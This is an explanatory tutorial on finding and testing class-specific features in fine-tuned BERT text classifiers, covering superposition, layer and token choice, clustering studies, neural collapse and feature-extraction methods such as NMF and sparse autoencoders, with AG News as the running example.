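# Finding and testing class-specific features in fine-tuned text classifiers

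## What a fine-tuned text classifier computes and what a class-specific feature is

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a film review as positive or negative, or a news story by newspaper section. A common way to build one is to take a transformer, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and train it further on labelled examples. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model that made this method standard. BERT is old and small by 2026 standards, but researchers still study the internals of classifiers built on it, partly because it is small.

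The network turns each text into a set of vectors. Researchers search these vectors for features, which are quantities computed from the vectors and proposed as units of meaning. A class-specific feature is active mainly on texts of one class. Researchers typically give such a feature a name like "the sports feature", and much of the difficulty of the subject is working out what they are claiming when they use that name.

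AG News is a convenient running example. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built this benchmark in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) from a corpus of 496,835 news articles. They kept only the four largest classes (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech) and used only each article's title and short description. Each class has 30,000 training texts and 1,900 test texts. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) reports a test error of 5.25%, or about 400 mistakes in 7,600 texts, for BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models.

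Zhang and colleagues tested a linear classifier that weighs counts of words and short phrases, and it reached 7.64% error on AG News. Because these counts are enough to classify most AG News items correctly, a feature that detects sports words and a feature that tracks the subject of the whole text will agree on most items, and only unusual texts can be used to tell them apart.

### One news item, from words to probabilities

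*A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019) reprints an item from the Sports class with the headline "Giddy Phelps Touches Gold for First Time". The description begins "Michael Phelps won the gold medal in the 400 individual medley" and then gives his world record time of 4 minutes 8.26 seconds.

BERT's tokenizer first cuts this into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, and rarer ones break into pieces. The tokenizer also adds a [CLS] token at the front and a separator at the end, which brings the item to about forty tokens. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three learned vectors, one each for the token, its position and the segment of the input it belongs to.

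These vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from the other tokens, on both sides, to each token's vector. A feed-forward network with 3,072 inner units then transforms each vector separately. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. The token vector for "gold" is the same here as in a story about bullion prices, but by the last layer its hidden state can also include information from "medal" and "Phelps".

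The [CLS] token is no word of the text, so whatever its hidden state carries about swimming must have come through attention. The classification head works from this one vector, the final [CLS] hidden state $h$. It has one weight vector $w_c$ and usually one constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and it computes a score and then a probability:

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

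The formula omits a small pooling layer that the released BERT has between $h$ and the head. Suppose the Phelps item gets scores of 1.2 for World, 5.0 for Sports, −0.6 for Business and 0.3 for Sci/Tech. The probabilities are then about 0.022, 0.966, 0.004 and 0.009, so the classifier picks Sports.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so adding 3 to all four scores doesn't change the probabilities. A quantity inside the network could therefore respond strongly to sport and still not affect the decision, if it raises all four scores by the same amount.

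### What fine-tuning changes

The base model was trained without the four class labels. Devlin and colleagues trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia to predict hidden words and to tell whether one sentence had followed another in the source. They note that the final [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning adds the head, which has 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights for four classes, and then adjusts both these new weights and all 110 million old ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For the Phelps item, the loss is −ln 0.966, or 0.035. If the label had been World, the same output would have given a loss of 3.83.

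Nothing else enters the loss, so it is the same whether the 0.966 comes from the subject of the story, the single word "medal", or an accident of the data, such as a news agency named only in sports items. The loss also has no term that favours keeping one concept in one place. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) compared base and fine-tuned models and found a shift, stronger in the deeper layers, from general words towards terms typical of the task. This shift is in which words activate the features, and it would occur whichever of the three kinds of evidence the model used to reach a low loss.

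### The candidate units

There is no agreed definition of a feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, calls how to define one among the most significant open questions in the field. In practice, people examine four kinds of unit.

A neuron, as Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, use the word, is one component of a hidden state: in BERT-base, one of the 768 numbers. It costs nothing to extract. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, are stricter and reserve the word for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. The 3,072 inner units of BERT's feed-forward networks qualify. The hidden states between layers mostly do not, since one could rotate them all, undo the rotation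 in the next weights and get the same outputs. (BERT's normalisation step rescales each coordinate separately, which weakens the argument a little.)

A direction is any vector $v$ of length 1 in the same 768-dimensional space, and the feature's value on a hidden state $h$ is the dot product $v \cdot h$. A neuron is the special case in which $v$ has a single 1 and 767 zeros. One simple way to find a Sports direction is to subtract the average hidden state of all other texts from the average for Sports texts. The head's four weight vectors also give directions, so in a sense every classifier has a Sports direction at its last layer. That direction shows what the head uses to score Sports, but very little about how the twelve layers computed it.

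A cluster, or encoded concept, is a group of token hidden states that lie close together at one layer, found without using the labels. For example, one cluster might contain "beat" and "defeated" from match reports, while "beat" from reports on company earnings falls in a different cluster. A hidden state is either in a cluster or not, unlike with a direction, which gives it a graded value.

The last candidate is a hidden unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild hidden states from a few active units at a time. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE on a BERT-base classifier for AG News. It has 6,144 hidden units, exactly 8 of which are active for each token's 768-coordinate hidden state. They applied the SAE to every token of a text, whereas *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text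 Classification* (2025) proposes using the [CLS] token for BERT-type models.

### Why single neurons mix concepts

There are eight times as many features as coordinates because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a unit in an image classifier that is highly active on both lipstick and wild boars. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, Haider and colleagues took the 30% of neurons with the highest activations for each class of a dataset. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 30%, though some of the observed overlap may come from neurons that are highly active on any English text.

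The leading explanation is superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are present at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks, and three concepts in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Give each concept a direction, 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Spacecraft | 0.5 | −0.87 |
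| Stock markets | −1 | 0 |

A text about swimming alone has the hidden state (0.5, 0.87). The dot product of this state with each concept's direction is 1 for swimming, −0.5 for spacecraft and −0.5 for stock markets. Setting negative values to zero recovers the concepts exactly, with 1 for swimming and 0 for the other two. But neuron 1 has the same value for swimming and for spacecraft, so anyone who inspects it alone will find that it responds to both.

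The overlap causes errors when concepts occur together. Swimming plus stock markets gives (−0.5, 0.87), and each of the two now reads 0.5, half its true strength. All three together sum to (0, 0), so each reads 0. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and it stays small only when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. They trained a network to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which makes all concepts equally important, states that directions can stay at right angles until the stored concepts outnumber the dimensions, after which they must overlap.

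In the toy networks, concepts that never occur together tend to share a dimension and point in opposite directions. In AG News, few items are about both swimming and bond yields. If the toy result carries over to fine-tuned classifiers, a neuron whose activation is high on Sports and low on Business may well store two concepts, one at each end of its range. But Elhage and colleagues themselves call it very unclear what generalises to real networks, and Sharkey and colleagues still treated the truth of the superposition hypothesis as open in 2025.

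The usual metrics also overcount superposition. They include neurons that are active for both senses of "bank", but *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that most of these neurons simply encode the word form. A neuron that is active on both Phelps's gold and bullion could likewise be encoding the word "gold".

### Five claims in "this is the sports feature"

Someone who calls a unit the sports feature may mean any of the following:

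1. It responds to sports words.
2. It responds to sports texts.
3. It is rarely active.
4. It is active on little else.
5. The classifier uses it.

A feature can be class-specific in one sense and not in others. For example, Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature that is active on the first number of a game score, such as the 21 in "21–14". It picks out sports texts without responding to sports words, since numerals appear in every class. The reverse can also happen. One of Haider and colleagues' examples is a real AG News item with the line "Coach joins the S&P 500". Coach makes leather goods and the story is about the stock market, but a feature that follows the word "coach" would still be active on it.

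Whether a feature is rare depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. Suppose a perfect text-level feature is active on exactly one token of every Sports item and nowhere else. It is active in 25% of documents, which is not rare. Sun and colleagues report an average of 44 tokens per AG News item, so the same feature is active on only about 0.6% of tokens. A feature can also be rare without being meaningful. In the SAE of Kerrigan and colleagues, the training procedure forces the average feature to be active on only 8/6,144 of tokens, or 0.13%, and this holds for meaningless features as much as for good ones.

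A rare feature can still respond to a mixture of classes. For example, a feature active on 40 of the 7,600 test texts, 20 from Sports and 20 from World, is very sparse but no more a sports feature than a world-news feature. Selectivity scores measure how strongly a feature favors one class, but they depend on the threshold for counting it as active. Kerrigan and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations all concern the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations include a World story in which someone is "shuttled" from one place to another and an item for Star Trek fans, so the feature looks exclusive to one class only when the threshold is high.

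The claim that people most often take for granted is that the classifier uses the feature. Kerrigan and colleagues say that their rankings of features by class show only correlation. Ablation tests for use by switching a feature off and recording what happens to the output. If some feature added 0.5 to the Sports score of the Phelps item, removing it would lower the score from 5.0 to 4.5 and the probability from 0.966 to 0.945. The classifier would be using the feature, but the prediction would not change, because plenty of other evidence also supports Sports. Ablation can also reveal features that the classifier uses for several classes. When Haider and colleagues masked the neurons most salient for one class, performance on the other classes dropped too, whichever of three standard methods had picked the neurons.

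Which claims matter depends on the reader's purpose. Someone checking a classifier for shortcuts wants to know whether it relies on a text's subject or on a giveaway word, so they mainly need to establish whether a feature responds to particular words or to whole texts, and whether the classifier uses it.

An impure feature, meaning one that is active on more than one class, may be more useful for diagnosing errors than a class-specific one. In *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022), an expert examined a BERT model with 94.79% accuracy on a subset of AG News and found that it most often confused Business with Sci/Tech. A typical case was a Business story about Google's stock market flotation. A feature for technology companies would be active on both classes, so it would fail any test of exclusiveness, but it might explain the mistake. Kerrigan and colleagues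 found a feature associated with Sci/Tech items misread as Business.

Auditors have the hardest job because they must show that a classifier does not rely on certain information, such as the nationality of the people in a story. Showing that removing one nationality feature does not change the classifier's output is not enough, because many other parts of the model may encode the same information.

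## Choosing the layer and the token to examine

Every search for features starts with choosing which hidden states to examine. BERT-base produces one vector per token at the input and another after each of its twelve layers, or about 520 vectors for the forty or so tokens of the Phelps item. Most papers call the input vectors layer 0, so layer 12 is the last. Some of these vectors cannot affect the prediction, and in many of the others the classes are hard to tell apart, so both are poor places to look for a sports feature.

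### What the classification head can read

In a standard BERT classifier, layer 12 computes the final [CLS] state, which is all that the head reads, from the states at layer 11:

$$h^{(12)}_{\text{CLS}} = F\Big(h^{(11)}_{\text{CLS}},\ \sum_j a_j\, V h^{(11)}_j\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight that [CLS] gives to token $j$, $V$ is a learned matrix, and $F$ is the rest of the layer. (BERT-base computes twelve such sums in parallel, each with its own weights.) The layer-12 states of "medal", "Phelps" and the other words don't appear in this formula or in the classification head's, so setting them all to zero would leave the Phelps item's probability for Sports at 0.966.

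At layer 11, the same words do matter. Suppose [CLS] gives "medal" an attention weight of 0.2, and deleting a sports feature from the layer-11 state of "medal" lowers $Vh$ by 1.5 along a direction that favours Sports. The sum then falls by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 along that direction. The attention weights also shift a little, because the layer computes them from the same states. A layer-11 word can affect the decision only through [CLS]'s attention to it. A layer-6 word has many more routes, since other words can pick up its information first and pass it on to [CLS] later.

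So a feature on word tokens at the last layer can correlate perfectly with a class and still have no effect on the prediction. Ablating any feature there gives a label-flip rate of exactly zero, so that result is no evidence about the particular feature being tested. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) reports a related finding from integrated gradients, a method that scores each token by its contribution to the output. At layer 12, the method picked out only the [CLS] token.

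Which final token states affect the prediction depends on the classification head. Some classifiers average the final states of all tokens, so the word states affect the prediction too. Models that process text from left to right, such as Llama 2, have no [CLS] token, so Yu and colleagues used the last token of the prompt instead. It's worth checking the head's code before extracting any states.

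### How clusters change from layer to layer

The wiring shows which states can affect the prediction, but not where the class information is. The most detailed evidence on that comes from Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-base, the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), and ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. The tasks, none of which was topic classification, were sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), hate-speech detection, and natural language inference (MNLI), where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

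Durrani and colleagues ran each task's training texts through the model and collected a vector for every word at every layer. They then used hierarchical clustering on each layer separately. Every vector starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the squared distances within clusters. They stopped it at 600 clusters per layer. Each cluster is one encoded concept. For example, one cluster from BERT consists of nouns ending in "y", and another of names related to television.

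Durrani and colleagues chose 600 clusters by judgement. Of two standard methods for choosing the number of clusters, one gave 10 and the other split the data into many clusters of fewer than five words. Such small clusters match categories too easily. For example, a cluster that contains only "bad" and "worse" perfectly matches "adjective". They therefore counted only clusters with more than five distinct words, and they found the same patterns with 1,000 clusters as with 600.

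To compare one concept with another, they used an alignment rule. A concept $C_1$ with $J$ distinct words aligns with a concept $C_2$ if

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{w \in C_1}\sum_{w' \in C_2} \delta(w, w') \ \ge\ \theta, \qquad \theta = 0.95,$$

where $\delta(w,w')$ is 1 if the two words are the same and 0 otherwise. The left side is just the share of $C_1$'s words that also occur in $C_2$. A cluster of 40 words needs 38 of them in the other concept. The rule works in one direction only. A cluster of 40 football clubs would align with a cluster of 200 sports names that includes them all, but the larger cluster would reach only 20% in the other direction.

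Durrani and colleagues first aligned the fine-tuned models with their base models. For sentiment, the overlap shrank with depth and vanished towards the top. At layer 0 it was 52% of clusters for BERT, 46% for XLM-R and 38% for ALBERT. They also mention an overlap of up to 40% through layer 5 and under 10% above it, but the caption of the figure they cite describes base models compared with themselves, so it is unclear whether those two numbers concern fine-tuning. ALBERT kept base concepts only in its first two or three layers. That makes sense because ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning that changes the top layers also changes the bottom ones.

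They then aligned the clusters with linguistic categories. In BERT, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech fell from 17.6% in the base model (about 106 of the 600 clusters in an average layer) to 11.2% (about 67) after fine-tuning on sentiment. In XLM-R, it fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. The drop was much larger in ALBERT, where the share that matched semantic tags, such as "colour" or "day of week", fell from 27.3% to 5.3%.

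The losses were mostly in the upper layers. In the last layers of the BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment, fewer than 5% of clusters matched a part of speech. As a check, Durrani and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech, and the share rose to about 84%, from at most 23% in the base model. The upper layers seem to reorganise around whichever labels the model is fine-tuned on.

Finally, Durrani and colleagues compared the clusters with the class labels. They called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its word occurrences came from sentences labelled positive, and negative by the same rule. Before fine-tuning, the models had only neutral clusters at every layer. After fine-tuning on sentiment, class-polarised clusters appeared in the upper layers of BERT and XLM-R, and from layer 3 onwards in ALBERT. Fine-tuning on hate speech gave similar results. Fine-tuning on inference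 produced no polarised clusters, and Durrani and colleagues suggest that this is because single words are good evidence for sentiment or hate speech, while inference depends on how two sentences relate. They also showed that adding words from the polarised clusters to a text can change the model's prediction.

AG News probably resembles sentiment more than inference in this respect, because word counts alone classify it well. But its clusters are more likely than sentiment clusters to be class-polarised before any fine-tuning. A cluster of team names, for example, would already be more than 95% Sports, because team names rarely occur in the other classes. In a topic classifier, a class-polarised cluster is therefore little evidence of an effect of fine-tuning unless the same clustering of the base model fails to produce it.

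Memory limits how many vectors can be clustered. Clustering 250,000 took 400 GB, and the AG News training set has about 5.3 million tokens (120,000 items averaging 44 tokens each). To reduce the number of vectors, Yu and colleagues dropped words that occur fewer than five times and sampled 20 occurrences of each remaining word, but kept every [CLS] state.

### Where the classes take over

Yu and colleagues' method, LACOAT, uses the same clustering to explain single predictions. Their main dataset was again film reviews, with 400 clusters per layer. They used a looser threshold, counting a cluster as positive or negative if 90% of its tokens come from reviews of that class. Unlike Durrani and colleagues, they clustered the [CLS] states along with the words.

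They report two quantities for each layer, and these are easy to confuse. One is the number of clusters with a class label. The other is an accuracy. For each text, they found the token with the most influence on the prediction, looked up its cluster, and checked whether the cluster's label was the class that the model predicted. The results for BERT are:

| Layer | Clusters with a class label, of 400 | Texts whose most influential token is in a cluster of the predicted class |
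|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49 | 4.06% |
| 9 | 70 | 31.94% |
| 10 | 156 | 99.57% |
| 11 | 223 | 99.71% |
| 12 | 311 | 99.25% |

The jump from 31.94% to 99.57% means that, at layer 10, nearly all the tokens that mattered most for the prediction were in the 39% of clusters that did not mix the two classes. The other 61% still mixed them, so this is not evidence that almost all of layer 10 is about sentiment.

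Part of the jump may also come from how the measure works. Layer 9 had only 4 positive clusters and layer 8 had none, so at layer 8 no text the model classified as positive could count as a match. If the most influential token switches from a word to [CLS] around layer 10, that would also raise the accuracy, because [CLS] has to encode the class by the final layer. Yu and colleagues took these measurements on training texts, whose labels the model had already seen.

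The toxicity results show that the measure can vary sharply between layers. For BERT, it was 50.07% at layer 4, 11.30% at layer 5 and 66.21% at layer 6, although the number of class clusters changed little (54, 53 and 63 of 600). Evidently, a few clusters can change the result greatly if they contain the most influential tokens. The cluster counts are more reliable, and they rise gradually in both tasks from about layer 9.

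The layer at which the classes become dominant also depends on the model. RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, had already reached 92.84% on film reviews by layer 8, while XLM-R rose from 32.63% at layer 9 to 92.06% at layer 10. Llama 2, which Yu and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning, peaked at 75.64% at layer 24 of 32 and was slightly lower at the final layer. For a new classifier, it is probably better to repeat the measurement than to assume that layer 10 is the right one.

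The absence of class clusters is weak evidence that a layer lacks class information. On the inference task, BERT had no clusters with a class label at layer 12, yet it classified 84% of test pairs correctly. Yu and colleagues suspect that BERT failed to capture the task, which is hard to reconcile with that accuracy. The classification head is linear apart from the small pooling layer, so the final [CLS] states must separate the three classes fairly well. More likely, the clusters fell short of the 90% purity required for a label.

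Individual clusters also become less distinct in the upper layers. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to assign held-out vectors to their clusters. For BERT on film reviews, its accuracy was 100% at layer 0 but only 68.24% at layer 12, where the right cluster was among its top five predictions 94.24% of the time. It may be easy to tell that a layer-12 vector belongs with the negative reviews, but much harder to tell which of the 230 negative clusters it belongs to.

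The clusters at layer 0 are a useful baseline. In the sentiment BERT, 49 of them already counted as negative and one as positive. Layer 0 comes before any attention, so these clusters can only reflect which words or positions are more common in negative reviews. Any class structure at layer 0 of a topic classifier will have the same kind of source. The [CLS] vector at layer 0 is the same for every text, so it contains no class information.

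### How much the lower layers change

Class clusters appear mostly near the top, but fine-tuning may also alter the layers below. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, measured how much it does so without using clusters. They computed the similarity between every pair of hidden states for 5,000 tokens, once in the base model and once in the fine-tuned model. The correlation between the two sets of similarities measures how well fine-tuning preserved the arrangement of the tokens, with 1 meaning no change.

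On Wikipedia sentences, the lower layers hardly changed. For the inference model, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. A question-answering model stayed close to the base model through layer 7, and a model for grammatical parsing began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. None of these models was trained on a topic task.

This seems to contradict Durrani and colleagues, who found that only about half of BERT's clusters survived even at layer 0 and concluded that all layers change substantially. The tasks differ, but the measures differ more. A correlation falls gradually when vectors move a little, whereas a cluster either passes or fails the 95% rule, and hierarchical clustering can turn one small early difference into different merges later. Without comparing two clusterings of the same model on different samples of text, we can't tell how much of the loss of 48% of clusters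 comes from fine-tuning and how much from the instability of the method. The correlations are the better guide here, so it seems safe to assume that the lower half of a fine-tuned BERT is mostly unchanged from the base model.

The correlations were lower for texts from the task's own dataset than for Wikipedia sentences, which means that fine-tuning changes the hidden states of in-domain text much more. Someone who collects hidden states from general text will therefore underestimate what the classifier has learned.

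Merchant and colleagues also tested which layers need to change. When they froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, accuracy on inference did not drop much until they froze the last two layers as well. But when they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest, the model came close to the full model's accuracy with only three layers, according to the text, or six, according to a figure caption. The task therefore doesn't require the top layers. As a first approximation, Merchant and colleagues suggest that training mostly changes these layers because they are closest to the loss.

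Their results on grammar suggest that clusters can miss information that the hidden states still contain. They trained small classifiers (probes) to read linguistic properties off the hidden states. After fine-tuning on inference, the part-of-speech probe's score fell by only 0.17 points from 97.53. Durrani and colleagues found that part-of-speech clusters had almost disappeared from the top of their fine-tuned models, including those fine-tuned on inference. Both findings can be true because clusters reflect whatever dominates the distances between vectors, while a probe can find information in directions that contribute little to those distances. So a sports feature that forms no cluster at some layer may still exist there as a direction.

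### The shape of the classes at the top

By the last layer, the states of each class have usually moved closer together. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied this in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* with a different kind of cluster. Their method uses the labels to group the states so that each group contains only one label and the regions enclosed by the groups don't overlap. Each class occupies a single region if there are as many groups as labels, but some classes are split across several regions if there are more.

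One of their tasks, which is close to topic classification, sorts questions into 50 semantic types using the [CLS] state. At the last layer of BERT-base, these states formed 162 groups before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards, so nearly every type ended up in a single group. A probe's accuracy on these states rose from 85.24% to 90.36%. In the smallest model of the family, which has two layers, the number of groups fell from 399 to 51.

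Zhou and Srikumar also measured distances between classes for their other tasks, which label words or pairs of words. Fine-tuning pushed the classes apart even where the base model already separated them. For example, *DirectProbe* (2021), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reports that the smallest distance between any two semantic roles of prepositions grew from 0.778 to 4.231 at the last layer. In the upper layers, the distances between classes still correlated at more than 0.5 with those in the base model, so classes that started out close tended to remain relatively close. If that carries over to AG News, the confusion between Business and Sci/Tech may partly come from the base model. However, Zhou and Srikumar had to leave the question types out of this analysis, so it isn't reliable evidence about [CLS] states.

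They also found that fine-tuning makes a model's representations of training and test texts less alike. In a four-layer BERT tuned for parts of speech, the correlation between the class distances in the two sets fell from 0.96 to 0.72. Features extracted from training texts may therefore look cleaner than they are, so it is better to measure them on texts not used for training.

In theory, the final states within each class could converge until only the differences between classes remain. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) described this pattern in networks that continue training long after they fit their data. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists its four parts: the final states of each class converge on their mean; the class means become equally far from their overall average and from each other; the head's weight vectors line up with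 these means; and the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean.

With the four classes of AG News, the means would form a regular tetrahedron, with a cosine of −1/3 between any two, and would occupy only 3 of the 768 dimensions. This would be the worst case for finding features. The Phelps item and a football match report would have the same final [CLS] state, and any SAE or clustering method could find only the four classes there.

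Real classifiers don't seem to get that far. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, point out that practical networks typically stop short of exact collapse, for instance because the last layers can't rearrange the states they receive at will. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested BERT-base directly, on toxic comments and on inference. They measured

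$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the states around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which is a kind of division for matrices. In one dimension, two classes with means at −1 and 1 and a variance of 0.25 within each class give 0.25 / 1 / 2 = 0.125. Full collapse gives 0.

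Hill and colleagues had expected collapse because their first explanation for another result depended on it, but it did not seem to occur within the usual number of training epochs. This fits with the 51 groups of Zhou and Srikumar, because a class can occupy one region and still be spread out inside it. AG News has balanced classes, which favour collapse, but no one has reported the measurement for it in these studies. If a classifier was trained for unusually long, it would be sensible to compute $\mathcal{NC}_1$ before searching the final [CLS] states for anything finer than the classes.

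### Topics are already in the base model

Almost all the evidence above comes from studies of sentiment, toxicity, inference or grammar, and topics may well behave differently. Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, studied how transformers learn topics from text without class labels. They combined a mathematical analysis with experiments on Wikipedia and on synthetic documents generated by latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model in which each document is a mixture of topics and each topic is a set of word probabilities.

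They found topic structure in the embedding layer, which supplies the token vectors at layer 0, and in the attention layers. The embeddings of same-topic words had a higher average dot product than those of different-topic words, and average attention between same-topic words was also higher. In the Phelps item, "medal" and "medley" would start with similar vectors, and attention would then mix more information between them than between "medal" and "minutes".

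Topic affects which words occur together, and a model that predicts hidden words has to learn these patterns. Sentiment affects them less, since "brilliant" and "dreadful" occur in similar contexts. This would explain why Durrani and colleagues found only neutral clusters in the base models for sentiment. It also suggests that the AG News classes become visible at lower layers than the sentiment results imply, and that much of the effect of fine-tuning on AG News is to collect existing topic information in [CLS]. Li and colleagues did not examine fine-tuned classifiers, so both suggestions still need to be tested on a fine-tuned topic classifier.

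The following choices suit a twelve-layer BERT whose classification head uses only the [CLS] token. The ranges for the upper layers come from sentiment and toxicity classifiers, so they are a starting point for topic classifiers.

| Question | Layer | Token |
|---|---|---|
| What separates the classes when the head decides? | 12 | [CLS] |
| Which distinctions within a class still reach the head? | 12, with 11 for comparison | [CLS], on unseen texts |
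| Which words supply the evidence for a class? | 8 to 11 | Words |
| Does a feature follow the word itself or its context? | 0, and one layer from 6 to 11 | The same word in texts of different classes |
| What did fine-tuning add? | Every layer, in the base and fine-tuned models | The same tokens in both, from the task's own texts |
| Where does the class first become visible? | 0 to 12 | Words and [CLS], measured separately |
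| Does ablating a feature change the prediction? | 0 to 11 for words, 1 to 12 for [CLS] | Whichever token the feature is active on |

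## Extracting candidate features

Once a researcher has picked a layer and a token, the next step is to turn the hidden states there into a list of candidates that someone can name and test. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, present a software library with 15 ways of doing this. Clustering puts each hidden state into one group. Most of the other methods write it as a sum of directions:

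$$h \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is its activation on this hidden state, and $b$ is a constant vector. The same $h$ has infinitely many decompositions of this form, so every method needs a further condition to choose one. That condition determines much of what the features look like, so it helps to know it before interpreting the results.

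### Neurons, independent components and matrix factors

The simplest choice is to use the 768 coordinate axes as the directions, which makes each neuron a feature. The sum is then exact and is the same every time, but neurons mix concepts. They are still a good baseline, because a more elaborate method adds little if its feature picks out Sports texts no better than a single neuron does.

Independent component analysis (ICA), which Comon introduced in 1994, looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent of each other. It only works when the activations don't follow a normal distribution, because a mixture of independent normal variables looks the same in every direction after rescaling. Topic features should suit ICA well, since they are near zero on most texts and large on a few. But ICA doesn't push any activation to exactly zero, so every component is somewhat active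 on every text, and the researcher has to choose a cut-off for counting it as active. ICA also finds at most one component per dimension, so it can't fully separate more concepts than there are dimensions.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) stacks the hidden states of $n$ texts as the rows of a matrix $A$ and approximates it by a product:

$$A \approx ZD, \qquad Z \ge 0,\ D \ge 0$$

In NMF, the $n \times r$ matrix $Z$ holds the activations, and the $r$ rows of $D$ are the directions. *COCKATIEL*, by Jourdan and colleagues (2023), applies NMF to text classifiers, with the rank $r$ setting the number of concepts. Because the parts can't cancel each other, each tends to stand for something present in the text. If a "medal" direction were (1, 0, 2) and a "swimming" direction (0, 1, 1), a text with three units of "medal" and one of "swimming" would have the hidden state (3, 1, 7). BERT's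 hidden states have many negative coordinates, so plain NMF doesn't apply to them directly. Semi-NMF, a variant that Poché and colleagues also offer, allows negative entries in $D$ and keeps only the activations non-negative.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main argument for using SAEs is superposition, since an SAE also has more directions than coordinates and relies on only a few being active at once. It has an encoder and a decoder:

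$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and may also zero some positive ones. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_j$. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. The SAE of Kerrigan and colleagues has 768 inputs and 6,144 features, so each of its two matrices has 4.7 million entries. The SAE therefore uses about 9.4 million weights to describe one layer of a model with 110 million.

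In the earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions, suppose each concept's direction serves as both its encoder row and its decoder column, and the constants are zero. A text with swimming at strength 1 and stock markets at strength 0.6 has the hidden state (−0.1, 0.87). The encoder computes 0.7 for swimming, −0.8 for spacecraft and 0.1 for stock markets. Setting the negative value to zero leaves two active features, and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.61). The squared error is 0.19, compared with the hidden state's squared length of 0.76.

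If the SAE may use only one feature, it keeps the swimming feature and the error rises to 0.27. The description then omits stock markets, even though the text was partly about them. Training would find better weights than these, but using fewer active features would still make a text's description less complete as well as easier to read.

### L1 penalty or TopK

The original way of enforcing sparsity is to add the sum of the activations, called the L1 norm, to the loss:

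$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features, but nobody knows in advance how many, so $\lambda$ needs tuning. The penalty also makes the nonzero activations too small. With a single feature of true strength 1, the loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE gives 0.9 instead of 1, and any concept with a true strength below 0.1 gets an activation of zero. An SAE could also lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the decoder's columns, so implementations usually keep the columns at a fixed length.

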